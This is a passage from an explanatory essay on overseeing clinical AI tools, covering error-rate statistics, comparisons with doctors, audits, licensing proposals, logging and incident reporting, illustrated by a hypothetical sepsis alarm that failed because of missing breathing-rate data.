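The standard deviation of the number of errors is √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of cases and p is the expected error rate. For 10,000 cases and an expected error rate of 2%, it is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 14. A count of 400 errors is about 14 standard deviations above the expected 200, and even counts more than three standard deviations above it are rare.

| Cases checked | Errors expected at 2% | Errors expected if the rate doubles | Standard deviation at 2% | Gap in standard deviations |
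|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 400 | 14 | 14 |

A surgeon who does 100 operations a year is in the top row, where a doubled death rate can easily look like bad luck. Software at a busy hospital could handle enough cases to reach the bottom row within months.

Someone still has to check cases to find the errors. If a doctor needed 15 minutes to establish the right answer in each case, checking 10,000 cases would take 2,500 hours. But the middle row shows that a random sample of 1,000 would be enough to detect a doubling. Checking that sample would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time, which is a trivial amount of work for a tool used at hundreds of hospitals.

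An auditor can also run software on old cases with known answers, as often as necessary and without risk to anyone, whereas a surgeon cannot repeat last year's operations. After an update, the auditor can run the same cases again and see which answers changed.

The calculation has limits. Errors may come in clusters, for instance when one laboratory changes how it records a blood test and the software misreads every result. The count would show a real problem, but the cause might be the laboratory. A total can also hide a high error rate in a small group of patients.

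Even so, it's reasonable to demand more measurement of software than of a surgeon. A hospital that fails to spot a poor surgeon is partly excused by the small number of operations each surgeon performs, but a company whose product handles thousands of cases a week doesn't have that excuse.

### As good as which doctor?

Suppose an audit finds that a tool is right 85 percent of the time. To decide whether that's good enough, a hospital needs to know how often its doctors are right, but it usually doesn't have that figure. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, observe that researchers are far keener to measure how algorithms perform than how clinicians do. One of the few exceptions they found is Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade the photographs.

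Without such figures, "as good as a doctor" has no fixed meaning. Mainz and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with the best doctor, the worst, the average, or whoever is available. They choose the best doctor who could reasonably have made the decision, since even the best specialists need time off. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30 percent wanted AI to match the best-performing dermatologist, a standard most dermatologists would not meet.

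Microsoft's studies show how much the choice of comparison matters. In 2025 the company reported that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85.5 percent of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20 percent. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the doctors had to work without the textbooks and help from colleagues that they would normally have.

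Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a newer version of the research, published in *Science* in October, that partly answers this objection. The system got 83 percent of the difficult cases right, compared with 22 percent for doctors without reference materials and 36 percent for those who could use textbooks and search the web. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

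All three are large leads, but the comparison doctors were generalists. The technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital, according to Park (2026) in the South Korean news outlet iNews24. The software might beat them too, but the study didn't test that. The study was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it didn't establish whether patients would do better.

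Individual doctors differ too. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, discusses another 2026 study in *Science*, which tested OpenAI's older o1 model on 76 real emergency patients. Using only what was known when each patient arrived, the model ranked the correct diagnosis first for 51 of them. One senior doctor did so for 42 and another for 38, so the model led one by 9 patients and the other by 13. Two doctors are too few to show what a typical emergency doctor would have achieved.

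*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, found that the studies used many different comparisons to evaluate AI. Eight compared the AI only with the correct diagnosis, so they couldn't show whether it did better than a clinician. In a study by Berg and colleagues, a radiologist found all 56 cases of disease and raised 90 false alarms among 702 healthy patients. The AI found 53 cases and raised 148 false alarms. In a study by Cao and colleagues, the AI found 70 of 76 cases, while local radiologists found 25.

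Whether an algorithm outperforms a doctor depends on the measure used as well as on which doctor it is compared with. Mainz and colleagues define accuracy as the share of all answers that are correct. By that definition, the radiologists in Cao's study were more accurate than the AI, at 97.9 percent to 94.5 percent, although they missed two-thirds of the cases. They scored higher because nearly all of the 3,705 patients were healthy and they raised only 25 false alarms, compared with the AI's 198. Whether finding 45 more cases justifies 173 more false alarms depends on how dangerous the disease is and what the follow-up tests involve.

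If doctors will use the tool as an adviser, a hospital should compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't, as *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends. Medical Economics cites an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI gave better results than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

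Doctors' unaided performance, the baseline for judging an algorithm, can also change. Ong and colleagues describe a study of doctors who regularly used AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. When these doctors worked without it, they found a growth in a share of examinations 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it. If their hospital measured their unaided performance only after that decline, the software would look better partly because the doctors had got worse. Hospitals should therefore measure their doctors' performance before introducing a tool.

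### Measuring the doctors too

A third answer to the charge of a double standard is to keep the demands on software and raise those on clinicians. Zerilli and colleagues' principle supports this answer, because they want regular independent checks of the performance of both people and machines wherever the stakes are high, including in medical screening. If hospitals followed their paper, most doctors would face far more testing than they do now, although the paper is usually read as a defence of AI.

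Hospitals could start with work that produces a clear answer, such as reading scans. An outside examiner could give the software and the radiologists the same 200 scans with confirmed diagnoses. The results would provide the missing baseline and might also reveal a radiologist who needed help. Ong and colleagues suggest that clinicians regularly handle some cases without AI, which would show whether their skills were declining.

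Doctors could reasonably object to being watched constantly. Hospital software can record how long a doctor looks at a scan and which warnings the doctor ignores, and a manager could use those records against a doctor who had complained about staffing. Doctors who feared this might also stop admitting mistakes to colleagues. Hospitals could promise not to punish doctors over everyday records, much as the FAA did for pilots' flight data. They could base decisions about a doctor's privileges on scheduled tests with rules known in advance.

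Measurement could also encourage defensive practice, in which doctors protect themselves at their patients' expense. A doctor judged on missed cancers can order a biopsy for everybody. Rasmus Arvidsson, one of the researchers on the Swedish survey, similarly points out that it's easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease if it labels everyone as sick. Examiners would have to count false alarms as well as missed cases for both doctors and software.

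AI gives doctors a new temptation to follow software because disagreeing with it looks bad afterwards. Physicians Practice (2026) warns that juries and medical boards may judge doctors by a standard that assumes they had AI's help. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a tool's accuracy shouldn't by itself create a legal duty to use it, and that professional bodies should help decide when it becomes part of normal care. Otherwise, doctors take a personal risk when they correctly overrule an alarm but can blame the software when they wrongly follow one.

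Tests with prepared cases avoid some of these problems because doctors can't raise their scores by turning away sick patients, as New York's heart surgeons allegedly did. These tests suit radiologists much better than surgeons, whose skill depends on their hands, or family doctors, who have to get a frightened patient to mention the right symptom.

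## Should clinical algorithms be overseen like doctors or like aircraft?

A hospital can treat a sepsis alarm much as it treats a new doctor: supervise it for a while, discuss its mistakes at the morbidity and mortality conference, and restrict its use if it performs badly. Or it can treat the alarm more like part of an aircraft: record its operation, test it regularly, and have outsiders investigate its failures.

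A 70-year-old woman is recovering from a hip operation. At midnight she is confused and breathing 28 times a minute, when 12 to 20 is normal. The ward's software gives her a sepsis score of 4, below the score of 6 that triggers an alarm. The nurse, who has too many patients, sees the low score, blames the confusion on painkillers and doesn't call a doctor. At five in the morning the woman's blood pressure collapses, and two days later she dies of sepsis.

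Three weeks earlier, the hospital installed new bedside monitors that store breathing rates under a different name, and nobody on the ward knows this. The software can't find the rates, and it treats a missing rate as normal. With the correct rate, the woman's score at midnight would have been 7.

### A new colleague on probation

Weiss and Richman suggest several ways to fit AI into the system hospitals already have. The medical staff could bar it from decisions that immediately affect patients, or require a doctor to approve every diagnosis and treatment it recommends. They could also monitor each new use of AI until they consider it safe, as they do under focused evaluation when a doctor gets a new privilege.

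Requiring a doctor's approval makes sense for software that proposes a treatment, but it doesn't help when an alarm fails to go off, because there is no recommendation to approve. Probation for a sepsis alarm therefore has to include checking patients it didn't flag. At Michigan, Epic's model would have left 819 of every 1,000 patients unflagged, and 44 of those (about 5 percent) had sepsis. A hospital with a similar alarm could read the charts of 100 randomly chosen unflagged patients. It would expect to find about five missed cases, with less than a 1 percent chance of finding none. At 15 minutes a chart, the review would take 25 hours, which even a small hospital could manage.

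But the hypothetical hospital could have done all this in the spring, and its patient could still have died in the autumn. A surgeon who operates well in May will probably still do so in October, but software depends on data from other machines, and a change to any of them can suddenly make its predictions unreliable.

Software can also get worse gradually. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) describes an investigation by STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which found that the performance of Epic's sepsis model had fallen over ten years from 0.73 to 0.53, barely better than chance. The causes included changes in how hospitals coded illnesses, which patients they treated and how staff worked. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the chart review for as long as it used the alarm. Doing so every three months would take 100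 hours a year.

### The alarm at the conference

Suppose the conference reviews the woman's death. The nurse says that the fast breathing worried her, and that she would have called a doctor if the hospital had never bought the alarm. Her colleagues couldn't have learned this from any computer record. They might ask for an extra night nurse and require staff to call a doctor whenever they're worried, whatever the score.

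They would be much less likely to discover the missing breathing rates. They know that the alarm misses some cases, so they would probably count this as one more, just as hospital staff dismiss many injuries as known side effects. Weiss and Richman would invite outside programmers to help. After a serious accident with an infusion pump, hospitals already ask an engineer to examine the pump and find out whether it or its user was at fault. A programmer who looked at the alarm's data might find the problem within an hour, but somebody would first have to suspect the software.

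Weiss and Richman doubt that peer review can cope with AI even with this help. They compare AI to "an uncooperative physician" whose reasoning colleagues can't follow. They also expect it to find patterns that no published research describes, so a committee judging its decisions would lack information the software had used. They think this could end peer review.

That goes too far, because a committee doesn't have to understand a prediction to see afterwards that the patient had sepsis. Their point about skills is harder to answer. Doctors can judge a colleague's operation because they do the same work, but few have built a predictive model.

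A conference that treats software as a member of the team may also blame a human member for the software's mistake. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous drug, and a nurse who is blamed for not catching the mistake. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes the rules that a hospital in Shenzhen, China, has written for such cases. The software's developers are liable for proven design flaws and inadequate training data, but a clinician who overrides a correct recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. The rules are clear, but they give staff a reason to go along with the software, as the nurse did.

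What the conference learned might never leave the hospital, because its discussions are confidential. Weiss and Richman think the legal secrecy around peer review will become harder to justify as quality review comes to depend on data that hospitals share. In the meantime, a hospital could keep the nurse's account private and still tell every hospital with the same monitors about the missing data.

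### A licence for software

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, take the comparison with doctors further and propose licensing AI. They argue that the FDA's device rules suit software with one narrow task, while language models already help with many kinds of diagnosis and treatment. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, sets out how a licence might work:

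1. The software passes an exam for each task it will do, then works under supervision at selected hospitals, like a junior doctor.
2. The licence specifies which tasks it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence.
3. Each hospital decides which of those tasks to allow, and can withdraw permission if the results are poor.
4. The software repeats updated exams every year, and a board reviews its results with patients.
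5. The board investigates complaints. It can order changes or suspend the licence, and it publishes a list of the models it has disciplined.

Publishing the list would be an improvement on the treatment of doctors, whose federal disciplinary file patients can't see.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in April 2026 for AI that works largely without supervision. Bergman explains it in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*. The software would have to match or beat the median human candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam. After a supervised trial, it would get a licence for a particular setting, such as a rural clinic that has lost its doctors, and would have to renew it every year or two. Developers' fees would pay for a new federal office to run the licensing system. Bergman argues that AI can't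 make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors if a doctor has to supervise everything it does.

An exam result means less for software than for a person. A medical student who passes has also spent years around patients, so examiners can assume a good deal that the exam doesn't test. Software may have been trained on the exam questions. Examiners could keep the questions secret, but that may not be enough. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI companies compete for good test scores. Secret tests usually brought scores closer to users' satisfaction, but in a few cases they widened the gap. Although this was only a simulation, it suggests that keeping the questions secret won't fix an exam that tests the wrong skills.

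A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs without a human's approval, and a Utah law allows this for some drugs. Bressman told Penn LDI that states experimenting with such licences should set clear standards themselves rather than leave the terms to developers.

One of those standards should be how many prescriptions doctors check before they stop checking every one. Suppose doctors check n prescriptions and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that happening is:

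(1 − p)^n

If doctors check n prescriptions and find no serious errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate they would still have a 5 percent chance of finding none. After 300 faultless prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 1,000 serious errors in the next 100,000 prescriptions. Doctors would have to check 3,000 prescriptions without finding an error to bring that figure down to 100.

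A licence probably wouldn't have saved the woman with sepsis. The annual exam would test the alarm on complete patient records, and the alarm would pass because it predicted well when it had the data. Bergman criticises a federal plan to review powerful models before release on similar grounds, saying that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", meaning wherever people use the software. Both licensing plans do require hospitals to monitor results, and that monitoring would do more than the exam to prevent a death like this one.

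A licensing board would also have to know whom to discipline. A hospital's chatbot may combine one company's model with another's adjustments and a third's add-ons. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* explains that Bressman's plan would license the base model, but the fault could easily lie in something another company added. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the journal that published the plan, says the main obstacles include identifying the responsible party and finding regulators with enough expertise.

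### A recorder for the alarm

Software could keep fuller records than an aircraft's recorders do. But Kroll and colleagues point out that companies rarely trace software's design decisions carefully unless regulators require it, as they do for medical devices and flight controls. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* recommends technology that lets hospitals find the exact point at which an AI-assisted decision went wrong, along with a national database of these errors.

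A useful log for a sepsis alarm would include the time of each score, the software version, the data the software received and whether anyone looked at the result. An engineer investigating the woman's death would see that her breathing rate was blank at midnight. They could enter the correct rate, run the software again and get a score of 7, which would show that the missing number had stopped the alarm from sounding. They could then search the same three weeks for other patients whose scores were too low, some of whom might still be on the wards.

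But the log would explain only part of what happened. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* warns that a failure in an emergency department or intensive care unit can be hard to trace to one source, because the result depends on the model, the data, the local routine, the screen and the people supervising it. All five could have contributed to the woman's death.

| Possible source | What might have gone wrong | How to find out |
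|---|---|---|
| Model | It gives too little weight to confusion in older patients | Test it on many past patients |
| Data | Breathing rates stopped arriving | Read the log |
| Routine | One nurse had too many patients | Interview staff and check the rota |
| Screen | A score of 4 appeared in reassuring green | Watch nurses use it |
| Supervision | Nobody had checked the alarm since the spring | Ask the hospital's AI committee for its results |

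If the hospital relied on the log alone, it would repair the data feed and leave the next nurse with just as many patients.

Kroll and colleagues also warn that documentation can become what the accounting scholar Michael Power calls "expensive but meaningless rituals." They argue that records make people safer only when staff use them to make decisions, and that a large volume of irrelevant records can be worse than none. The invented hospital could have kept a perfect log for three weeks without anyone noticing that one column was empty. A daily count of missing values would have exposed the fault on the first day if a specific person had been assigned to read it.

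### Reporting a silence

Once the hospital finds the fault, it should warn others. ECRI, a patient safety charity, has run a confidential reporting network for medical equipment since 1972, and in August 2026 it opened the network to problems with AI. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, explains that ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and follow it up with the hospital. If other hospitals could be at risk, ECRI warns them, the manufacturer and regulators such as the FDA. Any hospital with the same monitors could check its own data that day.

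ECRI can't make anyone send a report or act on a warning, and staff can report only what they notice. When ECRI surveyed 124 people responsible for quality and safety in hospitals, 31 percent had seen AI output they thought was wrong or misleading in the past year, and another 35 percent weren't sure whether there had been errors. Nine percent knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The real share is probably higher, since so many couldn't tell whether errors had occurred.

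In 2023 a group led by the computer scientist Elizabeth Bondi-Kelly proposed borrowing more from aviation. *Stratospheric safety standards*, an MIT article by Ouyang, describes two of the group's main ideas. People who report unsafe AI would get limited immunity, as pilots do when they report their mistakes to NASA, and an independent authority similar to the NTSB would examine AI systems that malfunction.

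Immunity would have to work differently in hospitals. Pilots usually confess to something they did themselves, and they want to keep their licences. The nurse is in a similar position, because she didn't call a doctor. But the people who know most about the software work for its supplier, which is more worried about lawsuits and lost sales. If the government protected the supplier from lawsuits as well, the woman's family could lose their chance of compensation. It would be fairer to protect individual staff who report promptly and keep companies liable for the harm they cause.

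An independent investigator could question the hospital, the software supplier and the monitor manufacturer, none of which can see the whole problem alone. It couldn't look into every missed case of sepsis, so it would be most useful stepping in when ECRI received similar reports from several hospitals.

It could also take a long time to set up. Bondi-Kelly's group points out that Congress took decades to build the American system, which has separate bodies for investigation and enforcement. Grace Wickerson, a member of the group, thinks existing agencies could do a lot in the meantime. For instance, Medicare could use its payments to encourage hospitals to choose AI that works fairly for all patients.

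### Testing software without seeing the code

Reports and investigations start after something has gone wrong, whereas an audit can look for trouble first. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, describe one with five stages:

1. Define what the software is for and which outcomes it should improve.
2. List the ways it could fail, and rank them by how likely and how harmful they are.
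3. Collect the software's documents, test data and earlier results.
4. Examine its errors, compare its accuracy in different groups of patients, and try cases designed to defeat it.
5. Decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it, and plan the next audit.

Liu and colleagues' main example was software that finds hip fractures on X-rays. It was wrong in only 2.5 percent of all cases, but an auditor who reviewed its mistakes found that many involved patients with abnormal bones or joints. In those patients, the software was wrong half the time. It also missed a badly displaced fracture that, according to one of the researchers, even a lay person would have recognised as abnormal.

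Another program for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays scored 0.94 when the X-ray showed a chest drain and only 0.77 when it didn't. A drain treats a collapsed lung, so the software did best on patients whose doctors had already found the problem. Epic's original sepsis model used antibiotic orders in much the same way.

Companies often refuse to show auditors their code because it's a trade secret. Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of what they need by entering new cases through a website and checking the answers. That would have revealed the problem with abnormal hips. But an auditor who entered complete records for the woman with sepsis would have seen a correct score of 7, because the fault lay in the connection between the monitors and the software. As Kroll and colleagues emphasise, parts that work properly can still make an unsafe system. Somebody therefore has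 to test the alarm inside the hospital, using the data it receives there.

After a serious failure, an investigator may need to see the code as well. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the most advanced AI companies show sensitive material to a few auditors on company premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors already work with secrets that would be very valuable to a competitor.

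An audit also needs consequences. Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance and immediately withdrawing software that falls below it. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar practice at large internet companies, where managers agree how much disruption they will tolerate and delay new features once disruption exceeds that limit. Such a rule is easier to agree on before anyone is attached to a particular product.

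Small hospitals would have to choose the rule for switching off an alarm carefully. A hospital with 130 cases of sepsis a year has about 11 a month. If its alarm normally catches 60 percent of cases, it will catch five or fewer of the 11 about a quarter of the time by chance. A rule that switched off the alarm whenever it caught fewer than half of a month's cases would switch off a normally working alarm about three times a year, and patients would lose whatever protection it gave them. It would be better to combine results from many hospitals, and to act at once on clear faults such as missing data.

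### Who should pay the auditor?

Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out these audits. They adapted their method from one that companies use internally, and they want developers and hospitals to work together, so the audits aren't necessarily external. They also warn that few clinicians have the technical skills. A small rural hospital couldn't hire its own team, but hospitals with the same supplier could share one. The shared team could test the model thoroughly once, and each hospital would then check its own data and read a sample of charts.

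Suppliers could pay for the shared team, but then the auditors would depend on the companies they judge. Brundage and colleagues say that the fee shouldn't depend on the result and that lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit. Even then, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's income counts as a threat to independence. That limit could be hard to meet in medicine, where a few companies supply most of the records software.

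Brundage and colleagues discuss other sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry. They don't choose between them, because there is little evidence on which works best. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from a bigger market for audits, but they argue for restrictions that would make such work less profitable.

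They think insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This argument is less convincing for sepsis alarms. A malpractice insurer pays only when a patient or family makes a claim, and the woman's family may never learn that the hospital had an alarm, let alone that it failed. An industry levy seems more promising, as long as a public body chooses the auditors. In the Gujarat experiment, factory auditors became much more honest under a similar arrangement.

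### When the approval is out of date

An audit gives a hospital information only about the version of the software that the auditors tested. Suppliers may update their products several times a year, and each new version may make different mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when something important changes. Each would name the model's version, its safety settings and how people use it. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

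Britain's medicines regulator plans to let manufacturers agree some future changes in advance, according to *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery*. It also expects continuous monitoring after sale, with reports through the Yellow Card scheme, which people already use to report side effects of medicines.

Agreeing changes in advance would spare suppliers a full review of every small correction. It wouldn't have helped in the invented case, because the supplier hadn't changed anything. To cover that case, the certificate would also have to list the equipment that feeds data to the alarm. Replacing the monitors would then have suspended the certificate until somebody confirmed that the breathing rates were still arriving.

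### Practising without the alarm

The nurse could still have saved the woman by trusting her own judgment. Pilots have faced similar situations. Ong and colleagues, three of whom work on flight safety at Lufthansa, describe the crash of an Asiana Airlines flight at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots thought the automatic throttle was controlling their speed, but they had set it up wrongly and didn't notice how slow the aircraft had become until it was too late to prevent the crash.

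Airlines try to prevent this by encouraging pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low. European rules also require 48 hours of simulator training every three years. The same training for 100 nurses would take 1,600 hours a year, roughly one full-time job, which a small hospital would struggle to afford. But a yearly one-hour exercise, in which the alarm stays silent while a simulated patient develops sepsis, would take 100 hours.

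Ong and colleagues also suggest "surprise breaks", in which a hospital turns off an AI tool without warning to see how well staff manage without it. This would be risky with a sepsis alarm that saves lives, so a hospital should start with simulated patients. Recording how often staff disagree with the software, which Ong and colleagues also recommend, is a safer way to look for overreliance. But staff who almost always agree may simply be using a very good tool. A simulation in which the software gives wrong advice would help show whether they rely on it too much.

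One proposal is to delay trainee doctors' use of AI until they have learned the basic skills. Otherwise some may never acquire the judgment that a hospital expects them to use when the software fails. This delay could be hard to arrange in a hospital where the software is already part of every patient's record.

Ong and colleagues point out another difference between automation in aviation and much medical AI. An automatic landing system has published limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. It also warns pilots when it reaches its limits. Ong and colleagues aren't sure that engineers can build language models that behave this way. A sepsis alarm is much simpler, and its supplier could easily make it display "breathing rate missing" instead of a reassuring 4. The nurse would then have had good reason to count the woman's breaths herself and call a doctor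 at midnight.
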